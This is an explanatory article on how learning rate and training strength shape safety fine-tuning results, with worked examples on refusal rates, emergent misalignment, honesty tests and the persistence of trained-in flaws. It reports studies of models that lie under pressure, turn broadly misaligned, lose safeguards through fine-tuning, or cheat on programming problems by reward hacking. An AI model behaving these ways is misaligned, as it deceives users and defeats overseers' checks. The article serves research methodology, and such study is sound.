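# Learning-rate sweeps and dose-response reporting for safety fine-tuning claims

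## What are the dose and the response in a fine-tuning experiment?

A learning-rate sweep is a set of training runs that differ only in the learning rate, which scales each change that training makes to a model. Dose-response reporting means publishing the behavior measured at every point of the sweep, as a curve, instead of the result of a single run. Machine-learning researchers have long used sweeps to find the learning rate that gives the best model. Many AI safety papers claim that further training made a language model refuse fewer harmful requests, lie more often or turn hostile to people, or that it failed to do so. The size of any such effect depends on how hard the researchers trained the model, so sweeps are also useful for evaluating these claims.

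The measured response can depend heavily on the learning rate. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write code with security holes. On unrelated prompts, it scored 2.38 points lower on a 10-point alignment scale than a copy trained on secure code. When they repeated the training at 0.03 times the default learning rate, the gap shrank to 0.56 points, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task.

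### How a run works

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, each training example pairs a prompt with a response that the model should learn to give. The model goes through the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is a number that is high when the model gave the correct token a low probability. The gradient then gives, for each of the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it), how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weights the other way:

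new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

If a weight is 0.500 and its gradient is 2, a learning rate of 0.001 moves it to 0.498 and a learning rate of 0.01 moves it to 0.480. According to *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026), updates overshoot when the learning rate is too large, and training becomes unstable or diverges. When it is too small, training is slow or stays stuck in a poor solution.

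Most fine-tuning of language models uses the Adam optimizer, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size. The size of an update therefore depends mostly on the learning rate and much less on the raw gradient.

A step is one update, computed from the average gradient over a batch of examples, and an epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. Schreiber and Goldstein's runs on open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) used 5,400 code examples in batches of 128, so one epoch is 43 steps, the last on a short batch. A second epoch would bring the total to 86 steps. Doubling the batch size would cut one epoch to 22 steps, each with a less noisy gradient. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints, copies of the model partway through the run, every five steps.

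The learning rate usually changes during a run, following a rule called the schedule. A constant schedule keeps one value throughout. A common alternative starts with warmup, in which the rate climbs from near zero over the first steps, and then lets the rate decay, often to zero. A paper that gives only the peak value therefore leaves out important information. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a study of ways to prevent misalignment during fine-tuning, mostly used a rate that fell linearly from 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero over one epoch. For longer runs, it switched to a constant 3.75 × 10⁻⁵, which is half the peak and so the average rate of the linear schedule, so that the first epoch would have roughly the same effect.

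The seed is the number that fixes a run's randomness, such as the order of the training examples. Two runs that differ only in seed end up with different weights, and sometimes with noticeably different behavior.

The experimenter also has to decide which weights to train. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Where a layer of the original model multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, the LoRA version computes

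Wx + (α/r)BAx

and only A and B change. A has r rows and B has r columns, with r (the rank) much smaller than the dimensions of W. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 32, LoRA trains 262,144 numbers where full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so before the first step the model behaves exactly like the original. The factor α/r multiplies whatever A and B have learned, which means that it too affects how strongly a given run changes the model. Schreiber and Goldstein used r = 32 and α = 64, a factor of two.

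A setting is one full choice of learning rate, number of steps, batch size, schedule and other hyperparameters. The dose is the setting's training strength, meaning how hard it trains the model. No single number fully measures training strength.

### What researchers measure

The oldest safety response is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. It is easy to compute because a program can search the answers for stock phrases of refusal. But a model can stop refusing without giving answers that would help a criminal. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) examined a claim that translating forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time, and found that the answers were generally vacuous or incoherent.

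Their alternative, StrongREJECT, is a graded harmfulness score from 0 to 1. A second language model, the judge, reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5 and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

so a refusal scores 0 whatever else it contains. An answer that does not refuse, with ratings of 4 for specific and 3 for convincing, gets (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.63. When Souly and colleagues compared automated methods with human labels, also on a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average and StrongREJECT by 0.01. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, use it as their main response when they measure how well 21 open-weight models keep their safeguards after fine-tuning and other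 tampering. The score mixes willingness with ability, by design. Gibberish scores 0, just as a refusal does, while a search for refusal phrases would count the same gibberish as a safeguard that failed.

Emergent misalignment is broad misaligned behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as the insecure code above. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025. To compute a rate, researchers ask the fine-tuned model open questions unrelated to the training data, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. Under the usual rule, set out in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish, but not factual errors. The judge's instructions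 in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) allow a completely false answer to score 100 for coherence if it makes sense as a reply.

The rate depends on more than the values of its two cut-offs. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one fixed set of answers several times and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge model and on whether an answer exactly at a cut-off counted. The rate also depends on the questions. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original study found a rate of 20% on eight questions picked after the fact for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Finally, the rate depends on whether the denominator includes incoherent answers. If a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are incoherent and 12 are coherent and misaligned, the rate is 12% of all answers or 20% of the coherent ones. The two figures diverge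 as harder training produces more incoherent answers.

Schreiber and Goldstein average the alignment scores instead of using the cut-offs. They report the difference in average score between a model fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned on secure code, so readers can't compare their result with a percentage from another paper.

Honesty is harder to score, because a false statement may be an honest mistake. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, therefore ask about the same fact in different ways. One prompt puts the model in a situation with a reason to lie, such as drafting a press statement. They also ask it directly several times, using neutral prompts, to establish what it consistently believes. The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its neutral answer, and the honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies. Ren and colleagues argue that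 older truthfulness tests such as TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, mostly measure accuracy. The distinction matters after fine-tuning, because a model that has forgotten facts will do worse on TruthfulQA without having become more deceptive. However, MASK does not count evasive answers as lies, nor any answer where the model has no consistent belief, so a confused model can look honest.

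*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on deliberately bad data and used honesty on the MASK test as the response. In one category, honesty fell from 56.9 to 34.3 with bad mathematics data and from 55.1 to 38.0 with bad medical data. In the disinformation category, bad code lowered honesty from 71.2 to 36.8 but bad mathematics data raised it, so dishonesty is evidently not a single response either.

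### What carries over from pharmacology

A drug's dose-response curve plots the dose on the horizontal axis, often on a logarithmic scale, and the measured effect on the vertical axis. *Dose-Response Relationships* (Farinde, 2025) describes these curves by their position along the dose axis (a more potent drug works at a lower dose), their maximum effect and their slope. Many curves stay almost flat up to a threshold dose, then rise steeply and level off. *Estimating the optimal dose of flupentixol decanoate*, a review of a long-acting injection for schizophrenia, found that treatment success climbs steeply from placebo to 10 mg every two weeks, peaks between 20 and 40 mg, and seems to fall at higher doses rather than level off. The review could not locate the threshold, because even 10 mg did far better than placebo.

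Raising a drug's dose can also cause harm after the benefit has plateaued. According to *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994), a guideline from the US drug regulator, the FDA, companies often first sold drugs at doses well onto the plateau. For example, such doses of thiazide diuretics, used for high blood pressure, left some patients short of potassium.

In fine-tuning, the dataset is the drug and training strength is the dose. The response curve plots a measured behavior, such as the refusal rate, against training strength. The original model is the zero dose. A copy trained at the same setting on harmless data, like the secure-code models of Schreiber and Goldstein, is closer to a placebo, since it goes through the whole procedure without the active ingredient. The threshold dose is the training strength at which the behavior first crosses a stated level, such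 as a refusal rate of 50%. Toxicity corresponds to capability loss, the drop in general ability that hard training can cause.

The analogy with drug doses fails in a few important ways. A pill's dose is measured in milligrams, but training strength has at least two dimensions, the learning rate and the number of steps, and it is not obvious that one can substitute for the other. Drug trials have a similar problem, and the FDA guideline warns that a response may depend on the cumulative dose or the length of exposure rather than the daily amount. But a milligram is the same amount in every trial, while the effect of a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ depends on α/r and on whether the schedule is constant or decays.

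The other failure is that a fine-tuning run produces only one subject, the new model, whereas a trial that gives one dose to 200 patients observes 200 separate reactions to the drug. Putting 2,000 questions to that model measures it precisely, but the next seed might have produced a different model. Schreiber and Goldstein scored 720 answers per model. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gap between insecure and secure training was 0.99 points with one seed, which was not statistically significant, and 2.06 points with the other, which was highly significant. One advantage over a drug trial is that every run can start from an identical copy of the same model, so the subjects do not differ before treatment.

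### Two curves that cross

An invented example shows what a single learning rate can hide. A laboratory fine-tunes one model on two datasets, A and B. The model refuses 95% of a fixed list of harmful requests before training. All runs use the same number of steps, batch size and schedule, and only the dataset and the learning rate vary. Afterwards the refusal rates are:

| Learning rate | Dataset A | Dataset B |
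| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 94% | 88% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 90% | 72% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 63% | 61% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 24% | 55% |
| 1 × 10⁻³ | 6% | 53% |

Which dataset does more damage to refusals depends on the learning rate. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, dataset B does more damage, by 18 points. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, the two look about equal, and at 3 × 10⁻⁴, dataset A does more damage, by 31 points. Three research groups that each picked one of these learning rates for ordinary reasons would publish incompatible conclusions, even if none of them made a measurement error.

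The whole table resolves the disagreement. B acts at a lower dose, but its refusal rate levels off a little above 50% and never falls to 50% in the range tested, perhaps because its examples affect only some kinds of request. A does little at first and then removes nearly all refusals, with a threshold dose for 50% somewhere between 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴. Farinde describes the same pattern in drugs, where drug Y is more potent than drug Z but has a lower ceiling, so which one is "stronger" depends on the dose. The FDA guideline suggests that comparing the curves of two drugs may be more valid and informative than comparing single doses, though this design was not yet common in 1994.

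Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics with standard LoRA and nine variants of it, over learning rates that spanned three orders of magnitude. One variant, PiSSA, gives the LoRA matrices A and B different starting values. Its best learning rate differed from standard LoRA's by a factor of ten. All ten methods finished within 0.84 percentage points of each other when each used its own best rate.

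## What can a result at a single setting support?

A research group that published only one row of the invented table above would have reported nothing false. Whether one row is enough evidence depends on what the group goes on to claim. Safety papers make four kinds of claim about fine-tuning:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Usual overreach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existence: "this data can break refusals" | One setting, with controls | Saying that the data breaks refusals at any setting |
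| Robustness: "this defense survives fine-tuning" | A search for counterexamples over a stated set of settings | Treating a few failed attacks at one learning rate as general resistance |
| Typical effect: "ordinary fine-tuning lowers refusal by X points" | Results from a realistic spread of settings, weighted by use | Presenting one convenient setting as the effect of fine-tuning |
| Comparison: "A is safer than B" | Each side at settings that suit it, chosen by the same rule | Running both sides at a setting tuned for one of them |

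Let h(s) be the share of harmful requests that a model answers after training at setting s, and h₀ the share before training. An existence claim holds if h(s) is clearly above h₀ for at least one s. A robustness claim holds if h(s) stays under a stated limit for every s in a stated set. A typical effect is the average of h(s) − h₀, weighted by how often people train at each s. A comparison between A and B uses h for A at one setting and h for B at another, so it depends on how the researchers picked the two settings.

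*Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, to analyze conclusions from tuning experiments. In modal logic, "necessarily p" means "not possibly not p". By the same reasoning, a defense is robust only if no setting in the set being considered breaks it. A result at a single setting can therefore refute a claim of robustness but can't establish it.

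### Existence and robustness

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made the best-known existence claim in this field, that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, for one epoch on Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions and answers, using the officially recommended learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batch size of 128. The share of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. With Dolly, a similar dataset, it rose from 0.6% to 12.1%. For each dataset, the original and fine-tuned models received the same system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), so a change of prompt can't explain the difference. A result at one setting is enough to support this claim, and a null result at another setting would not refute it.

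An existence claim about a dataset still needs evidence that the data caused the effect. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) includes a control that other studies could copy. The control kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the human-written answers with ones the model had generated before training. The training procedure was the same, but the content was no longer new to the model. Harmfulness was only slightly higher than in the original model, and far lower than after training on the human-written answers. The content or format of the answers therefore caused most of the increase in harmfulness, rather than the mechanics of training.

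The measurement can also fail. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For Qwen-3-4B, the checkpoint with the best ARC accuracy had a harmfulness rate of 48.7%, up from 27.0% before training, as measured by Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. But when they read the answers of models trained this way, they found that many were a single letter, and that Llama Guard had marked many of those letters unsafe. Someone who saw only the two percentages would conclude that training had broken the model's safeguards, when the model had largely lost the ability to answer in sentences.

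Robustness claims need far more than one run. Suppose a defender tests 20 settings drawn at random from the stated set. If 14% of the settings in that set break the defense, the safeguards would still survive all 20 tests about 5% of the time, because 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. With a single random draw, a defense that fails at 95% of settings would also pass 5% of the time. An attacker needs only one setting that works, so searching for harsh settings is more informative than sampling at random, and such searches have overturned published claims in re-evaluations of tamper-resistant defenses. Users can also leave the tested range through ordinary carelessness. When Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate on Alpaca to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and tried smaller batches, harmfulness generally increased.

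### Can better settings avoid the damage?

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), Kwak, Alssum and colleagues challenge the common belief that fine-tuning inevitably harms safety. They fine-tuned Llama models on the Dolly, Alpaca and ORCA datasets and varied ordinary hyperparameters such as learning rate, batch size and number of steps. Good choices cut unsafe responses to adversarial prompts from 16% to about 5% without making the models less useful. They also propose keeping an exponential moving average of the weights, a running average in which recent steps count most. This smooths the path of training and, in their experiments, outperformed methods that mix in extra safety data.

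This result is good evidence against the claim that fine-tuning inevitably damages safety, because a single setting that yields a useful and safe model refutes a claim about every setting. Whether 5% is safe depends on the models' rate before fine-tuning. If it was already 5%, fine-tuning did no measurable damage. If it was 0.3%, as for Llama-2-7b-Chat in the experiment by Qi and colleagues, this setting avoids most of the damage but not all of it.

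Their broader conclusion is that poor optimization choices often cause the safety problems that people blame on fine-tuning itself. The evidence for this is weaker, partly because they measured unsafe responses by keyword matching, which searches for stock refusal phrases. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) compared automated judges with thousands of human labels in *SORRY-Bench*, a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0% when agreement is no better than chance and 100% when it is perfect. Keyword matching scored 37.3%, and a small language model fine-tuned for the task scored 81.0%.

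Subtracting one rate from another probably doesn't cancel out this error, because the error changes when training alters how a model phrases its refusals and how often it writes nonsense. Keyword matching counts a model as unsafe if it declines in new words, and as safe if it apologizes and then complies. Some of the fall from 16% to 5% could therefore be a change in wording, though it would be surprising if all of it were. A language-model judge would help, but wording can bias it too. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 such judges and found that apologetic phrasing alone could skew their preferences by up to 98%.

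Finding a safe setting also doesn't show that people use it. If nine in ten practitioners trained at the setting that gives 16% and the rest at the one that gives 5%, the average would be 14.9%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 6.1%. The experiment is compatible with both averages because it doesn't measure what share of practitioners use each setting. It does show that a rate of 16% depends partly on the setting, so a paper reporting such a rate should not attribute it to the dataset alone.

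### How far trivial changes move the score

Fraser and colleagues asked how much a safety score varies when nothing important changes. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Dolly and on an equally large subset of Alpaca (14,624 examples each). Every run used LoRA, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64. They repeated each run with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs. Including the runs on self-generated answers, this gave 150 checkpoints. They measured the share of the 440 *SORRY-Bench* requests that a model fulfilled, according to the benchmark's own fine-tuned judge.

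The seed mattered most for Llama-3.2-1B trained on Dolly. After four epochs, one seed gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 and another gave 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests. The answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes word choice partly random, so the gap reflects randomness in both training and sampling. Scores also varied when the same model answered the same questions five times, and the spread was generally wider after fine-tuning than before. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the Llama models' average score in every case but had no discernible effect on the Mistral models. Even for Llama, the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a group with only one run might have concluded the opposite.

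The 9-point gap was the most extreme case, but it gives a sense of how much runs can vary. Five draws from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a range of 9 points suggests a standard deviation of about 4. The difference between two single runs at the same setting would then have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. If a paper compared two defenses with one run each, the random seed alone could produce a 5-point gap.

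The existence claim held, since fine-tuning made every open-weight model substantially more harmful than the original with every dataset and seed. But the size of the effect varied, and typical-effect and comparative claims depend on that size. Fraser and colleagues never varied the learning rate, so the spread in their results is a lower bound on the disagreement to expect between papers that also choose different rates.

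Studies of longer training show how such disagreements arise. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness rose or stayed level after the first epoch. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, using a learning rate ten times as high, found that it generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell. The learning rate may not explain this difference, because the studies also used different judges. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tried the *SORRY-Bench* judge on Llama-3.2-1B, which both studies tested. Compliance often rose over the five epochs by that judge's scores, while harmfulness fell by Llama Guard's. The choice of test prompts can also reverse a conclusion. After training on grade-school mathematics, their Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on the *SORRY-Bench* requests but less safe on another set of harmful prompts.

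### Comparisons need two suitable settings

Cooper and colleagues show how a comparison that looks fair can mislead. They repeated a well-known experiment that trained an image classifier with several optimizers, tuning the learning rate and leaving Adam's other options at their defaults. Adam did worse than simpler methods such as stochastic gradient descent. When they also tuned ε, a small constant in Adam's formula, the optimizers performed about equally well. Statistical significance did not prevent the misleading result, because a significance test accounts for noise between runs but not for the researchers' choice of which settings to search.

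Google's guide *A scientific approach to improving model performance* calls the learning rate a nuisance hyperparameter, meaning one that researchers must tune separately for each option to compare the options fairly. The ten LoRA methods are an example, since they finished within a point of each other once each had its own learning rate.

Safety adds a complication, because it is not obvious what to tune for. If each side gets its safest setting, the winner may be a run that barely trained the model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose choosing settings by accuracy on the task that the user wanted the model to learn. They compared LoRA with SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts the weight changes after LoRA training to preserve safety. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B trained on science questions:

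| Method and selection rule | Task accuracy | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 74.1% | 3.6% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 69.9% | 6.7% |
| SafeLoRA, safest checkpoint | 67.7% | 3.3% |

SafeLoRA looks less safe than LoRA under one selection rule and slightly safer under the other, and it is less accurate under both. On the mathematics data, SafeLoRA's most accurate checkpoint came within a point of LoRA's accuracy and gave fewer harmful answers (3.2% against 6.9%). Whether SafeLoRA is safer therefore depends on the task and the selection rule. The comparison is also incomplete because Vishnubhotla and colleagues selected among LoRA ranks, trained layers and epochs but kept the learning rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴ throughout.

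Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, make a similar argument about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Most papers report each attack at a single operating point, usually the one with the highest success rate within their budget. Beyer and colleagues recommend matching attacks on either budget or success rate, because unmatched comparisons are often uninformative unless one attack is better on every measure. The equivalent in fine-tuning would be to match two methods on task accuracy and then compare harmfulness. Using the same judge for both methods doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Beyer and colleagues compared the verdicts of two common judges on more than five million answers and found biases of up to 24% that depended on which model had written the answer.

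### "Sweeps cost too much"

Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $17.42 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini once on Alpaca and $37.95 to do so on Dolly, which has longer texts. Testing five learning rates with three seeds each would take 15 runs, costing about $261 on Alpaca and $569 on Dolly. Most academic groups could afford that for a small model, but 15 runs may be too expensive when the model is large or training is long. Fraser and colleagues also worry about the environmental impact of repeated runs.

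Beyer and colleagues give the best argument for small experiments, which is that they let people test ideas quickly and that even a little data will reveal a large enough effect. This is right for claims that an effect exists. For example, a jump from 0.3% to 16.1% was large enough to show an effect without a sweep.

For the other claims, a tight budget is a reason to claim less. Google's guide advises fixing a hyperparameter when tuning it would be a greater burden than the resulting caveat, and accepting that the conclusions may not hold at other values. A group that can test only one learning rate can still publish if it states the rate in the claim as well as in the appendix. It can also run fewer models more times each. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be worth more than single runs of five models.

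Skipping the work also shifts some of it to other people. Beyer and colleagues point out that when every paper tests on its own small subset of prompts, later researchers have to retrain models and rerun baselines before they can compare results. The same applies when every paper uses its own learning rate.

### "The default is the setting that matters"

Most people who fine-tune a model are not researchers, and many presumably accept the software's default learning rate. One could therefore object that a result at the default describes real-world use, while a sweep mostly tests settings that nobody uses. This objection has some force for claims about the typical effect, because a common default should get a large weight in the average.

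But there is no single default. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for a supervised fine-tuning tool, gives a default learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, decaying linearly over three epochs with no warmup. A LoRA recipe in the *TRL documentation*, for the same software library, uses 2 × 10⁻⁴. The default batch size is eight examples per device, so the total batch size depends on the number of devices. With the 14,624 examples that Fraser and colleagues used, one epoch is 1,828 steps on one graphics processor and 229 steps on eight. OpenAI's fine-tuning interface accepts "auto" for the batch size, learning-rate multiplier and number of epochs, which leaves the choice to the company.

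A hosted service may also add its own safeguards. The GPT-4o-mini models that Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned became less harmful on average than the original, and the training log recorded a safety evaluation by OpenAI. Results at that service's settings are weak evidence of what the same data would do to an open-weight model.

Documentation also doesn't show how often people change the defaults. Someone who wants a model to do well at a task has a reason to try several settings and keep the most accurate result, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe as normal practice. In their experiments, the most accurate checkpoint was usually the one from the last epoch. Someone who wants to remove safeguards has even less reason to stay at the default, so a robustness claim tested only at the default leaves out the people the defense is meant to stop.

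## Can a higher learning rate stand in for more steps?

Fine-tuning papers and software defaults differ in both learning rate and number of steps, so comparing two results requires a way to convert one quantity into the other. One rule is to multiply them and treat the product as the dose. This rule follows from the arithmetic of training under certain conditions, but real fine-tuning runs can depart from it by a factor of 50 or more. By this rule, 100 steps at 10⁻⁴ and 1,000 steps at 10⁻⁵ are the same dose, because both products are 0.01.

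### When the product works

In plain gradient descent with a learning rate of η, the weights after T steps are

w_T = w₀ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

If the gradients at all T steps are close to some g, their sum is about Tg and a learning rate of η moves the weights by about ηTg, so only the product of rate and steps matters. This still holds if the gradient changes over the run, as long as each step is small. A low-rate run then passes through nearly the same weights as a high-rate run, in more steps.

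A model with a single weight shows where this stops being true. Suppose the loss is w²/2, so that the gradient is w, and training starts at w = 1. Each step multiplies the weight by (1 − η). These four runs all have a product of 1:

| Learning rate | Steps | Final weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.366 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.349 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two runs give nearly the same result, but the last two don't. At any learning rate above 2, each step overshoots so far that the weight grows without limit. If the loss curved twice as sharply, that threshold would be 1.

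Language models also have a maximum usable learning rate. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B did not beat its baseline in 16 configurations at a rate of 3 × 10⁻³, and the highest usable rate depended on the model. Raising the rate can therefore reduce the number of steps only up to a limit.

If the learning rate changes during a run, the natural extension is to add up the rates of all the steps. *BLOCK-EM* used this sum to replace a decaying schedule with a constant rate of half the peak, but called the match rough and drew no conclusions from it. A constant rate also gives twice the sum of a cosine schedule that decays from the same peak to zero. That fits another result in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, where switching from cosine to constant helped only if the chosen rate was too low. Near the top of the range, the switch made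 training unstable.

The distance a weight moves also depends on how consistent its gradient is from batch to batch. Adam moves every weight by roughly η per step, so a weight whose gradient always has the same sign moves about ηT in T steps. If the sign flips at random, most steps cancel out and the typical distance is only η√T. In that case, a run with a tenth of the learning rate and ten times the steps moves the weight about a third as far, and it would need 100 times the original number of steps to move it the same distance.

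### A test on Qwen3-235B

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw in order to study it. A common robustness claim is that the flaw survives ordinary training. One group of safety researchers tested how much such claims depend on the learning rate. They trained a model only on prompts where it already behaved as they wanted, and checked whether an unwanted behavior on other prompts went away.

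In one of their settings, each prompt told the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise, and the model obeyed. Every training prompt had the flag at 0, so answers about elephants were already correct. The researchers then measured how often the model mentioned elephants when the flag was 1. Obeying the flag represented the hidden flaw because it was visible only on prompts absent from training.

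The other seven settings worked in a similar way. Models learned to keep writing Spanish when the prompt called for English, to ignore a language tag, to avoid capitals when asked for them, or to stay informal when asked to be formal. Two settings concerned adult and childlike voices. The last tested whether a model would start reward hacking, which here means cheating on programming problems, even when told not to.

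The main model was the large, open-weight Qwen3-235B-A22B. The researchers trained it with LoRA at rank 8, the Adam optimizer, batches of 32 and learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. In most settings, GPT-4o-mini generated the training answers. The reward-hacking setting used a smaller Qwen model, rank 32 and batches of four.

The test of the product rule compared a checkpoint at step T of a high-rate run with one at step kT of a run whose rate was k times lower. The high-rate checkpoint was chosen to have lost less than 10% of its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. In every setting, the high-rate run had removed substantially more of the unwanted behavior. Often it had removed all of it, while the low-rate run had changed little.

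They also recorded the threshold dose (learning rate times steps) at which the unwanted behavior fell to 50%. The low-rate runs used 4 to 56 times the dose that the high-rate runs had needed. Some low-rate runs had still not reached 50% when training stopped, so their ratios are minimums, and the behavior might never have gone away.

If 100 steps at 10⁻³ are enough, then by the product rule 1,000 steps should be enough at 10⁻⁴. A ratio of 4 raises that to 4,000 steps, and a ratio of 56 raises it to 56,000, which is 1.8 million examples in batches of 32. A group with an ordinary budget would stop long before then and report that the flaw resists training. The researchers therefore recommend trying rates about ten times the usual ones before claiming that a flaw resists training.

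The researchers repeated several settings ten times with the training examples in a different order, and tentatively estimated that their thresholds are uncertain by a factor of 4. Chance could therefore explain a single ratio of 4, but not a ratio of 56, and probably not a gap in the same direction in all eight settings. A more serious limitation is that the "flaw" was always a form of ordinary instruction-following. A flaw that researchers had trained into a model might be easier or harder to remove at a low learning rate.

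At the first checkpoint where the behavior had changed, the high rates had also lowered performance in many settings on mathematics Olympiad problems and instruction-following tests. A small amount of further training often restored most of the lost performance and left the new behavior largely in place. For the elephant model, this took ten steps with four Olympiad answers each. The researchers suspect that the high rate had suppressed these abilities without removing them. A capability loss that 40 examples can reverse is a weak reason to dismiss a high-rate result.

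### Why the low-rate runs may have stalled

The Qwen experiment shows that the product rule failed but not why. The best clue comes from a 2026 study of forgetting, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. In it, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each on chat data, at a range of learning rates, until the models overfitted. At any given training loss, the models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from those of the original model.

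To find out why, Rofin and colleagues measured the loss and the rotation at several points along each of the first 100 steps. The rotation grew roughly in proportion to the length of the step. The loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly, so longer steps brought diminishing returns. Suppose that a step of length α adds α units of drift and lowers the loss by α − α²/2. The drift per unit of loss is then

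1 / (1 − α/2)

which is 1.05 for a step of 0.1 and 2 for a step of 1. With steps ten times as long, the model drifts nearly twice as far by the time it reaches the same loss. Starting from a model whose loss surface was more sharply curved had the same effect as raising the learning rate.

This suggests an explanation for the Qwen result, though it is conjecture. At a low rate, the model may learn to imitate the training answers with very little drift. It then has almost nothing left to learn, so further steps increase the product of learning rate and steps but barely move the model, and its behavior on other prompts stays the same. At a high rate, the model may drift far enough to change that behavior before the loss levels off. Measuring drift in both kinds of run would test this.

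Another possible explanation is that behavior on the other prompts changes mainly through near-random movement of the weights. In that case, a learning rate k times lower would need k² times as many steps, so the product of learning rate and steps would be k times larger. The learning rates in the Qwen comparisons differed by factors of 6 to 30, which is compatible with ratios of 4 to 56, but a range this wide would fit many explanations.

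Rounding could also keep a run with a low learning rate from changing the weights. Many training programs store weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so an update smaller than 0.00006 leaves the weight unchanged. A typical Adam update at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ would then have no effect, no matter how many times it was repeated, while one at 3 × 10⁻⁴ would change the weight. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports this kind of rounding during reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own answers and a reward for good ones. But the models performed just as well when trained in a more precise format, so the lost updates had not mattered much. LoRA should also suffer less from rounding, because its added matrices start at or near zero, where bfloat16 can represent much smaller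 changes.

### What else could go on the horizontal axis?

An experimenter chooses the learning rate and the number of steps before training. Other candidates for the horizontal axis measure what training did to the model, so they are more like the concentration of a drug in the blood than the dose taken. Curves from different settings can line up when plotted against these measurements, but an experimenter can't choose the measured values in advance.

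Training loss is the easiest to record, since every training program already computes it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked whether the learning-rate schedule affects misalignment in ways the loss does not capture. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA on risky financial advice, using cosine schedules with and without restarts, and cyclic schedules in which the rate repeatedly rises and falls. They then looked for pairs of runs where the one with the lower loss was still better aligned, and recorded the largest gap in alignment on a scale from 0 to 100.

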